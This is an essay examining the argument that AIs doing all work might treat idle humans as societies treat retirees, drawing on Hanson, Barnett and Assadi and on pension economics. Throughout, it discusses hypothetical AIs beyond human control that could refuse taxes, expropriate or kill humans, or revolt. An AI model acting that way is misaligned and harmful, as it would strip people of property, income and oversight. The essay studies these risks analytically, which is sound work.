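# Humans as retirees in an AI economy

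## What would it mean for humans to retire in an AI economy?

The retiree comparison is an argument about how artificial intelligences (AIs) might treat humans who no longer do useful work. Modern societies support millions of retired people who produce nothing for sale, and rarely kill them or take their property. Some writers, first among them the economist Robin Hanson, infer that AIs that did all the work might also leave humans in peace. Critics reply that retirees have protections that humans would lack among AIs, such as votes and working relatives.

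"Idle" humans here are people whose labour has no market value because AIs do every job better or more cheaply. They may still be busy with gardens, grandchildren or chess.

### The imagined economy

The scenario assumes that AIs do nearly all the work, that humans do not fully control them, and that the AIs could together overpower humanity if they chose to.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 paper, gives a strict version of the assumption about work, in which unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, so whoever uses them can automate human labour entirely. Some people might still have jobs, because they may be willing to work for any wage, however low, and because robotics may lag, keeping human manual labour useful for longer than mental labour. What a human can earn is therefore more important to watch than how many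 humans have jobs. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, describes an economy in which nearly all pay for work goes to robots or their owners. Robots also make most of the decisions that require detailed knowledge of circumstances, though humans might still choose broad policies. Hanson thinks such an economy could double in size roughly every month, whereas today's takes about fifteen years.

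The scenario assumes that humans do not fully control the AIs. AIs run the firms, the power stations and perhaps the police. Humans are the legal owners and pass the laws, but cannot compel the AIs if enough of them refuse. An owner would therefore collect an AI's earnings only as long as that AI, or the other AIs that enforce the law, cooperated. If humans did have full control, the people in charge of the AIs would decide how everyone else lived, and the dispute would be a more familiar one about taxes and power among humans, though with very high stakes.

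The assumption about force explains why the AIs' tolerance matters, since humans who could defend themselves would not need it. It requires only that the AIs would win a conflict with humans, not that they are hostile, conscious, or even inclined to act together.

In late 2026, humans are still some way from retiring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months, and the November update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI judgement lags behind, and METR's staff found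 none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), and labour force participation was 61.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no economy-wide displacement in US payroll records. They do find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed peers, but they treat this gap as descriptive rather than causal. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026.

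### Why trade in labour does not settle the matter

People who worry about powerful AIs often fear conquest. One reply is that AIs would rather trade, and some legal scholars have argued that the right laws would make trade better than war for both sides. War uses up resources and destroys things the winner might have wanted. Workers are also poor targets for plunder, because their skills die with them. This reply is persuasive as long as humans make things that AIs want.

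Economists have a standard argument that humans will always make such things, called comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she cannot bill. By the same reasoning, AIs could be better than humans at everything and still gain by hiring them.

The comparative advantage argument depends on the lawyer's hours being scarce, but software can be copied. In MIT IDE's interview *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson grants that a few humans and a few machines might both always find work, but sees a danger in being able to make more machines than anyone needs. He notes that cars are now better than horses at almost every transport task. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for 50 cents' worth of computing, and a human needs ten hours to produce the same draft. No buyer will pay the human more than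 50 cents, which comes to 5 cents an hour. Comparative advantage still holds in theory, and the human can still sell the draft, but the pay is too low to live on.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects comparative advantage to keep humans relevant in the short term. He expects AI eventually to become so cheap and so broadly effective that the comparative advantage argument no longer applies.

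Once human labour is worthless, humans would still have land, shares, mines and buildings to exchange. But there would be less reason not to plunder them, because killing a landowner doesn't destroy the land the way killing a skilled worker destroys the skill. Many humans would also own nothing to exchange. The remaining question is whether AIs would tolerate owners and dependants who produce nothing. Retired people are the obvious group to look at, because they are numerous, most no longer work, they often own valuable things, and most are not killed or robbed.

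### Property, transfers and family

Retired people typically live on some mix of property, transfers and family support. An AI economy would change each of these differently.

Property means savings, shares, a house or a rental flat. A person who lives on income from property rather than work is a rentier, so a retiree with a good portfolio is effectively one. Of the sources of income, property survives automation best, at least in theory. Hanson expects human income to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy does. Taken literally, with a doubling every month, $1,000 of shares would become about $4.1 million in a year, though that would buy less than it does now if AIs were bidding for the same land and energy. People without assets would not benefit from this growth, and many people start with very little. *Redistributive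 Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that labour is naturally spread across the population, because each person has one brain, while ownership of capital is highly concentrated and ownership of AI services even more so.

Insurance is also a form of property, because a policy that pays out if its holder's labour loses its value is an asset. Hanson recommends that people secure assets or insurance in advance. A policy only helps if it is bought beforehand and the insurer still exists and is willing to pay afterwards.

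Transfers are income that comes from other people's earnings or taxes, such as a state pension. For idle humans, the closest equivalent would be a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Amodei has suggested a large one, though he doubts it would be more than a small part of the solution. Today workers pay for most transfers, directly or through their employers. In the AI economy there would be no human wages worth taxing, so the money would have to come from human owners of capital or from the AIs themselves. Governments already tax human owners, but AIs could overpower a government that tried to tax them.

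Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a different use of the tax system: taxing capital to distribute ownership as well as wealth directly to citizens. People who depend on transfers would become property owners. This would make them safer only if AIs respected shareholders more readily than benefit claimants, which is far from obvious.

Family support covers money, housing and care from relatives, mostly from grown children. It works because the relatives are at different stages of life, so a daughter can earn while her retired father does not. If all humans retire at once, as Hanson expects in his version of the future, she stops earning too. Relatives could no longer bring in income from work, but they could share a house or split a dividend. They could also still provide care, which may matter more than money to a frail person.

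### Two kinds of pension

Pensions straddle property and transfers, and the difference between the two main types turns out to matter a good deal here.

A funded pension draws on assets saved in advance. If a worker saves $5,000 a year for 40 years and earns 3 percent a year after inflation, she retires with about $377,000, which will pay her roughly $25,000 a year for 20 years. Her pension is property, so if AIs replace every worker the day after she retires, her fund still owns its shares. The fund may well do better than before, because the firms it owns shares in no longer pay wages.

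In a pay-as-you-go pension, contributions from current workers fund the pensions of current retirees. Suppose three workers each earn $50,000 and contribute 10 percent, which provides one retiree with $15,000. If only two workers remain, the retiree gets $10,000 unless the contribution rate rises to 15 percent. If no workers remain, the retiree gets nothing at any contribution rate, because there are no wages to collect from.

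The scheme could continue with a different tax base. Suppose all four people are now idle and AI-run firms nearby produce $1 million a year. A 6 percent levy on that output would pay each of the four the same $15,000. The arithmetic is easy, possibly easier than it is for ageing societies now. The difficulty is that the four have no means of enforcing the levy if the firms decline to pay.

Funded pensions therefore look safer, but they fully protect only people who finished saving before their labour lost its value. A 25-year-old who has made three payments into the same savings plan has about $15,500, and when wages disappear she has no way to make the other 37. Younger workers like her get partial protection, and children get none unless somebody gives them assets.

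Retirees who live on shares and those who live on a state pension both eat food that somebody else produces that year, not food that a pension fund has stored. The shareholder's claim to the food rests on property law and the state pensioner's on tax law. In the imagined economy, AIs would produce the food for both.

### The human with no assets

A person's income is the sum of four things:

income = wages + returns on property + transfers + gifts

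People who don't work earn no wages, and if they also own nothing, they earn no returns on property. They have to depend on the state or on charity, including support from family. Hanson warns that humans without sufficient assets, insurance or charity could starve. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), wages gave most households their claim on the economy's output in the industrial era, so a very large number of people could end up in this position.

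When the same sum covers the whole human population, payments between humans cancel out, because each adds to one person's income and subtracts from another's. This applies to gifts, taxes on some humans that pay for others' pensions, and wages that humans pay each other, which might be plentiful if people go on preferring human yoga teachers and priests. Humanity's total income is therefore the returns on what humans own (including what their governments own) plus whatever AIs hand over.

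Suppose one person in a group of ten owns shares that pay $200,000 a year, and the other nine own nothing. A 45 percent tax on the owner's income provides $10,000 for each of the nine. If AIs expropriate the shares, taking them by force or by law without adequate compensation, the owner loses her income and the nine lose their payments. People without assets therefore have a stake in whether AIs respect property, unless the AIs are willing to support them directly.

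### Losing influence, losing income, losing life

Discussions of this future often conflate three outcomes that need not happen together. Humans could lose influence, so that AIs decide what happens in the world and human wishes no longer matter much. Humans could lose income, because AIs seize their property or end their transfer payments. AIs could also kill them.

People can lose influence but keep their income and safety. A pensioner who moves abroad usually cannot vote in her new country's national elections, but she may live there very comfortably for thirty years. Someone who goes bankrupt can lose their income and still have influence as a voter. Work also supplied things other than income, influence and safety. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists status, identity, routine and participation, which people who retire today often miss even when they are not poor, powerless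 or in danger.

These outcomes can also lead to one another. People with no influence have no good way to contest a cut in their transfers. Lost income can then lead to death, even if nobody intends any harm. For example, if AIs bid up the price of land and energy, an income that once fed a person may no longer be enough.

The retiree comparison is better evidence about some of these outcomes than others. Societies rarely kill retired people or seize their savings, which is some evidence about whether AIs would kill humans or take their property. It is hardly any evidence about whether humans would keep their influence, since a man in a nursing home can have a secure pension and almost no say in anything. For humans without assets, the relevant fact is that societies pay pensions even to people who saved nothing. Supporting these humans would require more of AIs than leaving owners' property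 alone, because AIs would have to give something up every year or let human governments collect it from them.

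## Who compares future humans to retirees, and what do they claim?

In a profile excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec says that industry's wealth already supports retired people, so people can retire earlier as industry becomes more efficient. With full automation, he says, everyone can retire at birth on a lifelong pension funded by a tax on corporations. He assumes that governments could collect this tax.

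Moravec discussed whether an automated economy could afford to support everyone, and it probably could. Robin Hanson's version of the retiree comparison is instead about why the machines would let humans keep anything at all.

### A country to retire in

Hanson compared future humans to retirees in "Prefer Law to Values", an October 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Around the same time, about two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that giving robots the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups were missing the big picture.

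Hanson suggested imagining that you had to emigrate. You would look for a country with people you already know and like, cheap goods, demand for your skills, and some assurance that nobody will rob or kill you, rather than one whose people were sickly or gave certain answers to a survey about their values. If you were retiring, you would care less about demand for your skills but just as much about the rest. Hanson thinks humans would be in this position once robots became vastly more capable than humans, and would mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. If robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, he thought humans could have a long and prosperous future, in a comfortable if not central place.

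The emigrant version partly avoids the objection about votes and working relatives, because a pensioner who moves abroad may have neither in her new country. But she can still protect herself by comparing countries before she moves, leaving if things go badly, and asking her embassy for help. Humans would have no such choice of AI economies, and no embassy backed by a stronger power.

One reader of the post asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson's preference for law makes most sense if obedience is easier to secure than good values, perhaps because robots would need some law to deal with one another anyway. Another reader objected that fair markets have only existed where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would also have to prevent any one robot from gathering all the power. This seems right,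 and Hanson's argument depends on preventing it, because a robot with no rivals would have no use for a law that keeps the peace among robots.

In April 2010, Hanson commented on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. As he recalls in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommended that humans and robots keep the peace with each other through institutions the same as or similar to those each group uses internally. He also wanted people to put less emphasis on the distinction between "them" and "us".

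### What some retired people thought

Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans* is Hanson's short account of presenting the comparison to about 70 retired people, in a 90-minute talk at George Mason University's lifelong learning institute. They quickly appreciated the analogy, but many thought only empathy stopped everyone else from killing retirees and taking their stuff, or from invading Mexico and taking its stuff. Hanson thought people find it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property.

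He gives no evidence in the post that his audience was wrong. Mexico is arguably a better example for him than retirees, since Americans presumably feel less for Mexicans than for their own parents, yet still don't plunder Mexico. But Mexico has an army, and its workers make things that Americans buy. Idle humans would have neither an army nor products that mattered to much stronger AIs.

A reader of this post raised a different problem, which is that robots that wanted to turn on humans would have an obvious characteristic to organise around, while no group that large is as clearly set apart in present societies.

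### "A reasonable hope"

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world in which most workers are ems, Hanson's word for software emulations of particular human brains. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and critic, quotes the book's main passage on human retirement in a 2016 Econlib review.

Hanson argues that ordinary humans could stay wealthy as a group because they own everything from which the em economy grows. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that they become the retirees of the new world. He says people today don't kill retirees and take their property because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political stability that everyone relies on, and because people have many direct social ties to retirees.

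He also concedes that working humans expect to retire one day, whereas ems don't expect to become human. He answers that ems would retire too, and that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. He concludes that ems may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans if they rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely interconnected ones, and also keep many direct social ties to humans.

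Hanson includes affection in his explanation, though someone who had read only "Retiring Humans" might think he dismisses it. Social ties are one of his two reasons and one of his two conditions. In his talk on *The Age of Em*, he again says that people spare retirees partly because they like some of them and partly because attacking them would endanger institutions that both groups share.

He also doesn't treat shared institutions as inevitable. One of the book's policy recommendations is to integrate and mix em and human institutions, and there would be little need to recommend this if it were bound to happen.

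In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, published later in 2016, Hanson repeats the comparison and adds that ems might not care enough to take what humans have. Ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave most of the rest of the Earth to humans. They could easily buy it, but wouldn't bother once they had energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. Humans would then be safe because ems didn't want their land, whereas retirees stay safe even though they often own houses that younger people would love to have. This safety may not last, because the em economy would double every month and its cities could soon need a lot more energy.

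Caplan doubts that "retirees" is the right comparison. Hanson says humans would start out owning the em economy, and Caplan thinks this would leave them ultimately in charge, as shareholders are in charge of a firm's workers. In a later exchange at Econlib, Caplan asks whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't personally assemble cars. Hanson agrees that humans could for a while own most of the em world and direct how its spare resources are spent. But in a comment under Caplan's original review, he notes that stockholders have little control over public firms today, so ownership would give humans power only if the ems who run things went along with it.

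Caplan also argued that even a small chance of expropriation in each em generation would soon add up. Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is "quite different from 'don't worry'", and that he could offer few guarantees. He expects the em era to last only a year or two and says little about what would follow it.

### Barnett's peaceful retirement

Matthew Barnett is more confident. He expects humans to become economically obsolete without mass violence, and to have enough time beforehand to secure a comfortable retirement.

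Barnett defended this view in January 2025 in the comments under *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), a post about how humans might slowly lose influence to AI. Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade when machines could do nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have land, businesses and investments. He said retirees already live comfortably without wages, on savings, investments and government welfare.

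Turner also asked what "lawfully" could mean if humans had lost their power over the law and the use of force. Barnett replied that any one person is far weaker than the rest of society, which could easily kill or rob him, yet most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. Turner was not persuaded and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat.

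The comparisons to a weak person protected by law and to chimpanzees are both imperfect. Everyone who might attack a weak person has reason to keep the law that protects him, because it protects them too, but AIs could have a law that protected every AI and no humans. On the other hand, chimpanzees never had courts or land registers for humans to take over, whereas AIs would start out in an economy that already had both.

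Barnett goes further than Hanson in thinking that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. His historical example is the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution, although individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. This example fits Britain much better than France or Russia.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer even as wages collapse. They calculate that if the economy grew tenfold and US tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. With roughly 265 million adults, this would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the US economy produces now but only about an eighth of what the larger economy would produce.

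They think governments would make such payments because rich countries have become steadily more generous. Public social spending in developed countries rose from less than 10 percent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They also cite children as a precedent. Machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play.

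*Life after work* is good evidence that a very rich society could afford to support idle people, and some evidence that human voters would want it to. It is much weaker evidence about what AIs would do if humans didn't control them. The essay compares humanity with the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 percent of the workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month, while migrants do most of the work. But Qatari citizens also run the state that employs the police, and their pensions would look less secure if the migrants could overrule the police.

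The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs and hopes to bring about full automation as soon as possible. The company has an obvious interest in the future looking comfortable, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Assadi's caveat

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, the chief of staff at Mechanize, proposes letting AIs with persistent goals earn wages, own property and make contracts. Unlike the legal scholars who hope that AIs will want to buy human labour, he allows for humans who do nothing useful and live entirely on income from what they own. He argues that AIs with property would hesitate to rob humans, because the precedent could make every AI's property less safe.

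The essay cites "Prefer Law to Values", but Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview, that he doesn't want to rely too much on the comparison to human retirees, because some norms about old people are very specific to humans.

This concession matters because, if working people leave retirees alone because of how humans feel about the old, the safety of retirees is evidence about those feelings and only weak evidence about property. Assadi relies instead on secure property being a focal point, an outcome people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to choose it. In his view, it doesn't depend on affection, shared values, or a balance of power. His version could therefore apply to AIs that felt nothing for humans, whereas Hanson's hope in *The Age of Em* includes social ties. But Assadi can't use the most familiar evidence,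 that millions of unproductive people are safe today.

The three writers' claims also differ in strength and kind. Hanson expresses a conditional hope about a short period. Barnett predicts what will probably happen. Assadi argues that a policy of giving AIs property rights would reduce the risk of a violent revolt, though he accepts that AIs with some goals would rebel whatever rights they had. He originally called his proposal the best way to reduce the risk, but deleted that claim after a reader pointed out that he hadn't compared it with many alternatives.

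### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but the retiree comparison seems to need something like the following premises:

1. Retirees are weak and produce nothing for sale.
2. Working people seldom kill them or take their property.
3. The reason is a feature of law and economics, not affection: robbing retirees would damage institutions that working people themselves rely on.
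4. The same feature would hold among AIs.

If all four premises are true, AIs would probably leave humans and their property alone. The first two are fairly safe to assume, although "weak" is an imprecise description of people who can vote. The third and fourth are disputed.

Hanson's retired audience rejected premise 3, and Hanson would accept only a weaker version, in which institutions are part of the reason retirees are protected. That version also weakens the conclusion. If affection also protects retirees, and AIs have no affection for humans, then humans would have to rely on institutions alone, and nobody knows whether those would be enough.

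It is also hard to tell whether retirees are protected by the law or by their families' affection, because people in countries with reliable courts usually love their parents too. Old people who have no family still keep their houses, which suggests that the law protects them. But the law may cover them because voters and legislators had ageing parents and expected to grow old themselves. In that case, the law would be protecting retirees, but human feelings and interests would be keeping the law in place.

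Assadi makes an argument that supports premise 4. He notes that people were hunter-gatherers for most of human history and had nothing like modern property rights. Bands expected skilled hunters to share their kills, and mocked, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. Respect for property is therefore probably not a human instinct, and large economies may develop it because they need it. AIs without human instincts might need it too. I think this is a decent reason to expect AIs to have some kind of property rules, but a weaker reason to expect those rules to include humans, as premise 4 requires.

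The argument needs a further premise to cover humans who own nothing. Taking someone's house may frighten other owners, but governments trim pensions fairly often without making anyone fear for their house. For this premise, Barnett and his co-authors point to the long rise in social spending. They accept that people with negligible capital might live badly or even starve, but consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

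### Ems are copies of people

Premise 4 is easier to believe about ems than about the AIs companies are building now. An em has the mental habits and memories of the person whose brain it copies. If a woman with an elderly father becomes an em, the em remembers him as her father. Hanson's condition about social ties is therefore met from the start, at least for the humans whom the ems remember. Still, most ems would be copies of a few hundred extremely productive people, and Hanson thinks they would regard ordinary humans with gratitude and perhaps nostalgia, but not much respect.

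Companies train today's AIs on huge amounts of human writing and then on particular tasks, rather than copying them from individual people. These AIs may therefore contain a lot of information about fathers, even though they have never had fathers.

The condition about shared institutions is also shakier for ordinary robots. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson compares humans to retirees only when discussing ems, which he treats separately from ordinary robots. He thinks ems could fit into existing firms, professions and cities because they are so human-like. If ordinary robots replaced humans directly, he expects a more jarring transition, with robots more likely to replace existing social arrangements wholesale with ones that suited them better. In 2009 he had applied the comparison to robots in general, but by 2016 his own reasoning gave less support to that broader version.

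However, the ordinary robots he had in mind in 2016 would come from software that accumulated slowly over centuries. Current AIs learned from human text and already work in human companies. Assadi says they don't seem to have a particularly alien culture, and that the values of most frontier models seem closer to his own than the average human's do. This is somewhat reassuring, but he bases his judgment partly on how well the models reason about morality in words, and an AI could do this well without caring about any particular human.

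Caplan draws almost the opposite lesson from ems. He expects their makers to copy the most docile and hard-working people they can find, so he concludes that ems would not seriously threaten humanity. Developers could similarly try to train AIs to be docile. If they succeeded, the AIs' obedience would keep humans safe, and whatever protects retirees would hardly matter.

Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would be such close substitutes for people that if they were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all of them. Machines less like humans would be more likely to leave some jobs for people. So ems might push humans into retirement faster than other AIs would, but they would also have more reason to treat retired humans well.

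## Why do working people support retirees?

Most pension systems move money from working people, who are the majority, to retired people, who are a minority. Yet pensions remain very popular even as they become more expensive (Bohn 2009). They are also nearly universal. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*, count at least 166 countries with a public old-age pension. In 1995 pay-as-you-go pensions cost 4.5 percent of national output in the US, 13 percent in Italy and over 20 percent in Sweden, according to Galasso and Profeta (2002), in *The political economy of social security*.

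Workers might accept supporting retirees because they expect to grow old, because retirees vote, because they would otherwise have to support their own parents, because they think old people have earned a pension, or because they generally respect laws and promises. It matters which of these motives drive their support, since an AI workforce would not age or have parents and so would share only some of them.

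### Samuelson's model

Economists usually start from Paul Samuelson's *An exact consumption-loan model of interest* (1958), which introduced what they now call the overlapping-generations model. In this model, young and old people are always alive together, and a new generation arrives as the oldest dies. Weil (2008), in *Overlapping Generations*, writes that few models so simple have had so much influence. Samuelson gave people three periods of life, but two are enough to show how the model works.

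Suppose every young person has 100 loaves of bread and every old person has none. Bread goes stale, so nobody can keep it for later, and there is no land or machinery to invest in. A worker would give up 40 loaves now in return for 40 in old age, but she has nobody to trade with. Today's old people would take the bread, but they will be dead when she wants it back. The people who could feed her later have not been born yet. If everyone relies on private trade, each person eats 100 loaves when young and starves when old.

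Now suppose each worker gives 40 loaves to an old person, on the understanding that the next generation will do the same for her. Each worker then eats 60 loaves when young and 40 when old. The first old people do best, because they receive 40 loaves without having given any.

A growing population makes the bargain better. If each generation is a fifth larger than the last, there are 1.2 workers for every old person, so a worker who gives 40 loaves later receives 48. That 20 percent return comes entirely from population growth, since nobody has invested anything. The Economist (2017), which retells the model as a parable about an island, notes that critics often liken America's state pension, Social Security, to a Ponzi scheme, and suggests that Ponzi principles may not always be so bad. An ordinary Ponzi scheme fails when it runs out of recruits, but a pension system gets new ones as long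 as people keep having children who grow up and work.

The bargain also requires that nobody can foresee a last generation. Workers who knew that no one would come after them would refuse to give 40 loaves, because they would get nothing back. The generation before them would foresee this and refuse too, and so would every earlier generation. Samuelson avoided the problem by assuming that there would always be another generation.

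Samuelson didn't think the market would produce this bargain unaided. *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története* (Banyár, 2014) explains that he believed it took a social contract of the kind Hobbes and Rousseau described, with social insurance as its modern form. Money is another solution. Workers could sell bread to the old for durable tokens and spend the tokens when they grew old themselves. They would then live on savings rather than a pension, but the tokens would be worthless if the next workers refused to accept them.

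Real economies do have land and machinery, so workers can save without help from the next generation. If savings earn 5 percent a year and total wages grow by 2 percent, a typical worker would do better to save than to join a pay-as-you-go scheme. Such a scheme benefits every generation only if total wages grow faster than savings do. Galasso and Profeta report that economists have largely set this explanation aside, partly because real economies don't seem to meet that condition. Samuelson's model therefore explains how successive generations could gain from supporting the old, but not why workers continue to support them when they have better ways to save.

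### What a selfish worker has to believe

Suppose a worker pays b now and expects to receive B in old age. If she cares only about herself, she supports the system when

d × p × B > b

where d is her discount factor, meaning how much a dollar in old age is worth to her compared with a dollar today, and p is the chance that she reaches old age with the system intact. If b is 20, B is 30 and d is 0.8, the promised pension is worth 24 to her at most, so p must exceed 20/24, or about 0.83. If she has a 90 percent chance of living long enough to retire, she must also be about 93 percent confident that the pension will still exist.

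A worker who will never be old has no chance of collecting a pension, so the promise of one gives her no reason to pay for retirees, however large it is. She might still pay for other reasons. AIs would be in the same position if they did not expect to become obsolete.

The condition assumes that a worker will get her pension only if she helps pay for today's pensions. If later workers would support her anyway, she could do better by keeping her 20 now and still collecting 30 later. So a selfish worker will pay only if she believes that refusing would put her own pension at risk.

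Galasso and Profeta describe models in which voters' own pensions depend on whether they support current retirees. Each generation pays the old only if every earlier generation has done so. Voters who refuse avoid the tax but get nothing when they retire. The threat is credible because younger voters save money by carrying it out. In Boldrin and Rustichini's *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, voters similarly decide whether to honour existing pensions and what to promise themselves for the next period.

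One weakness of these models is that they allow almost any outcome. Voters could support large pensions, small ones or none, depending on what they expected later voters to do. People's expectation of growing old can help keep a pension system going, but it doesn't explain how large the system is or why a country has one.

Many young people also seem to doubt that the system will last. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that about half of American millennials expected to get no money from Social Security, but about six in ten millennials opposed cutting benefits to repair its finances. Since these shares add up to more than 100 percent, at least about a tenth must have held both views.

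Someone who really expected never to receive a pension would have no selfish reason to defend the system. But some of these millennials may have been thinking of their parents. Others may have been grumbling about politicians rather than estimating a probability, or may have feared that cuts would make their own pensions even less likely. Opposing cuts in a poll also requires no sacrifice. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that self-interest doesn't explain everything.

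### Retirees as voters

Retirees vote, but they cannot win elections alone. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin report that in the late 1990s, people over 65 made up 22 percent of voters in Sweden and 33 percent in Germany, both of which had old populations by world standards. Theories that rely on votes therefore have to explain which other voters side with retirees.

In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning suggested that middle-aged workers support public pensions. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin give a simple example with three generations of equal size, no interest and no growth. Young and middle-aged people each pay 10 per period, and old people each receive 20. A middle-aged voter can't recover what she has already paid, so she compares one more payment of 10 with a pension of 20 and votes yes. The old also vote yes. A young voter would pay 10 twice and receive 20, so she breaks even. If she values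 money at 0.8 of its worth for each period she has to wait, she loses, because her payments cost her 18 in present terms and her pension is worth 12.8. The pension still passes because the other two generations outvote the young.

Some evidence suggests that middle-aged voters face this incentive. For several US presidential elections, Galasso calculated the return that the median voter, aged about 44, could expect from Social Security. Counting only future contributions, this return was almost always higher than the return on other investments.

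Browning's argument depends on voters choosing a pension system once and for all. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin ask what would happen if somebody proposed suspending pensions for one period. The young and the middle-aged would each keep their contribution of 10 and still expect 20 in old age. Only the old would lose, so the suspension would win by two generations to one. The same proposal could win again in the next period, and the old might never receive anything. Workers would reject a suspension only if they believed later voters would punish them for it, so their support again depends on uncertain predictions about what later voters will do.

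In Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Social Security* (1990), voters assume that today's decision has no effect on future pensions, so p plays no part. Support for pensions instead arises because workers care a little about their parents and because the system redistributes from rich to poor, since contributions rise with wages while everyone gets the same pension.

Suppose workers earn $100 on average and each has one retired parent. A 10 percent tax then pays for a pension of $10 per retiree. A poor worker who earns $40 pays $4, and her parent receives $10. If she values a dollar for her parent as much as 50 cents for herself, the pension is worth $5 to her, so she votes for it. She would not give her parent money herself, because each dollar she gave would be worth only 50 cents to her. An average worker pays $10 for the same benefit and votes against it. If there are enough poor workers,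 they and the retirees form a majority.

Conde-Ruiz and Galasso (2005), in *Positive arithmetic of the welfare state*, similarly describe a voting coalition of retirees and poor young workers. They add that retirees are the most homogeneous group of voters, which helps explain why pensions have wider support than other welfare programmes.

Tabellini's theory does not fit well with how pensions work. In 130 of the 139 countries that Sala-i-Martin studied, pensions vary with the retiree's past wages. Studies of the American system find little redistribution from rich to poor, and some poorer countries seem to redistribute the other way. Poor workers would be the larger part of Tabellini's coalition, so one would expect them to demand more redistribution. Tabellini also acknowledges that all the young voters in his model would vote against pensions if the government could pay every young person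 a lump sum instead.

### Pensions without elections

If retirees get their pensions because of voting, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) compared 90 countries between 1960 and 1990, using each country's average public pension spending as a share of national output and an index of democracy from 0 to 1. Twenty-two countries scored 1 in every year and 17 scored 0.

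Democracy is unlikely to have a large positive effect on pension spending. Fully democratic countries spent 3.71 percentage points more of their output on pensions than fully undemocratic ones, a large gap given that the average for all countries was 2.19 percent. But democracies also tended to be richer and have older populations. After adjusting for income and the share of people over 65, the estimated difference was 0.86 points in the other direction, with democracies spending less. That estimate has a standard error of 0.42, so it would be unwise to conclude that democracy reduces pension spending.

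Age mattered much more. Each additional percentage point of the population over 65 was associated with about 0.6 points more pension spending, so a country where 12 percent of people were over 65 would typically spend about 5 points more than an equally rich and democratic one where 4 percent were.

The researchers also looked at nine countries in detail. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, yet their pension spending grew at about the same rate as democratic Italy's, both before and after they became democracies. In Chile, General Pinochet's government added almost 40 percentage points to employers' payroll tax rates between 1973 and 1975, rather than cut pensions and other social spending during a deep recession. Only Greece fit the voting theories. Spending there hardly grew under the dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 and rose quickly a few years after the dictatorship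 ended.

Other studies found similar results. Tabellini added a measure of democracy to his own comparison of countries and found it "always insignificant". Lindert studied 21 countries between 1880 and 1930 and found that democracies and non-democracies spent about the same after adjusting for income and age. The journal version of *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2010) still finds only a weak correlation between democracy and pension spending after controlling for other factors.

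The comparison has limits. Many countries, especially poorer ones, are missing data for much of the period. The figures also exclude military pensions, which may be more common in dictatorships, though including them would probably strengthen the case against the voting theories. A more serious problem is that dictators may copy democracies because they fear revolution. Voters in Italy, for example, might then have been partly responsible for pensions in Portugal under its dictatorship. Mulligan and colleagues found no strong evidence that countries imitate their neighbours, but a dictator could also imitate a democracy on another continent.

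The evidence is against the idea that retirees need votes to get a pension at all, but votes may still affect how much they get. Among the democracies in Lindert's study, those with higher turnout spent more on pensions.

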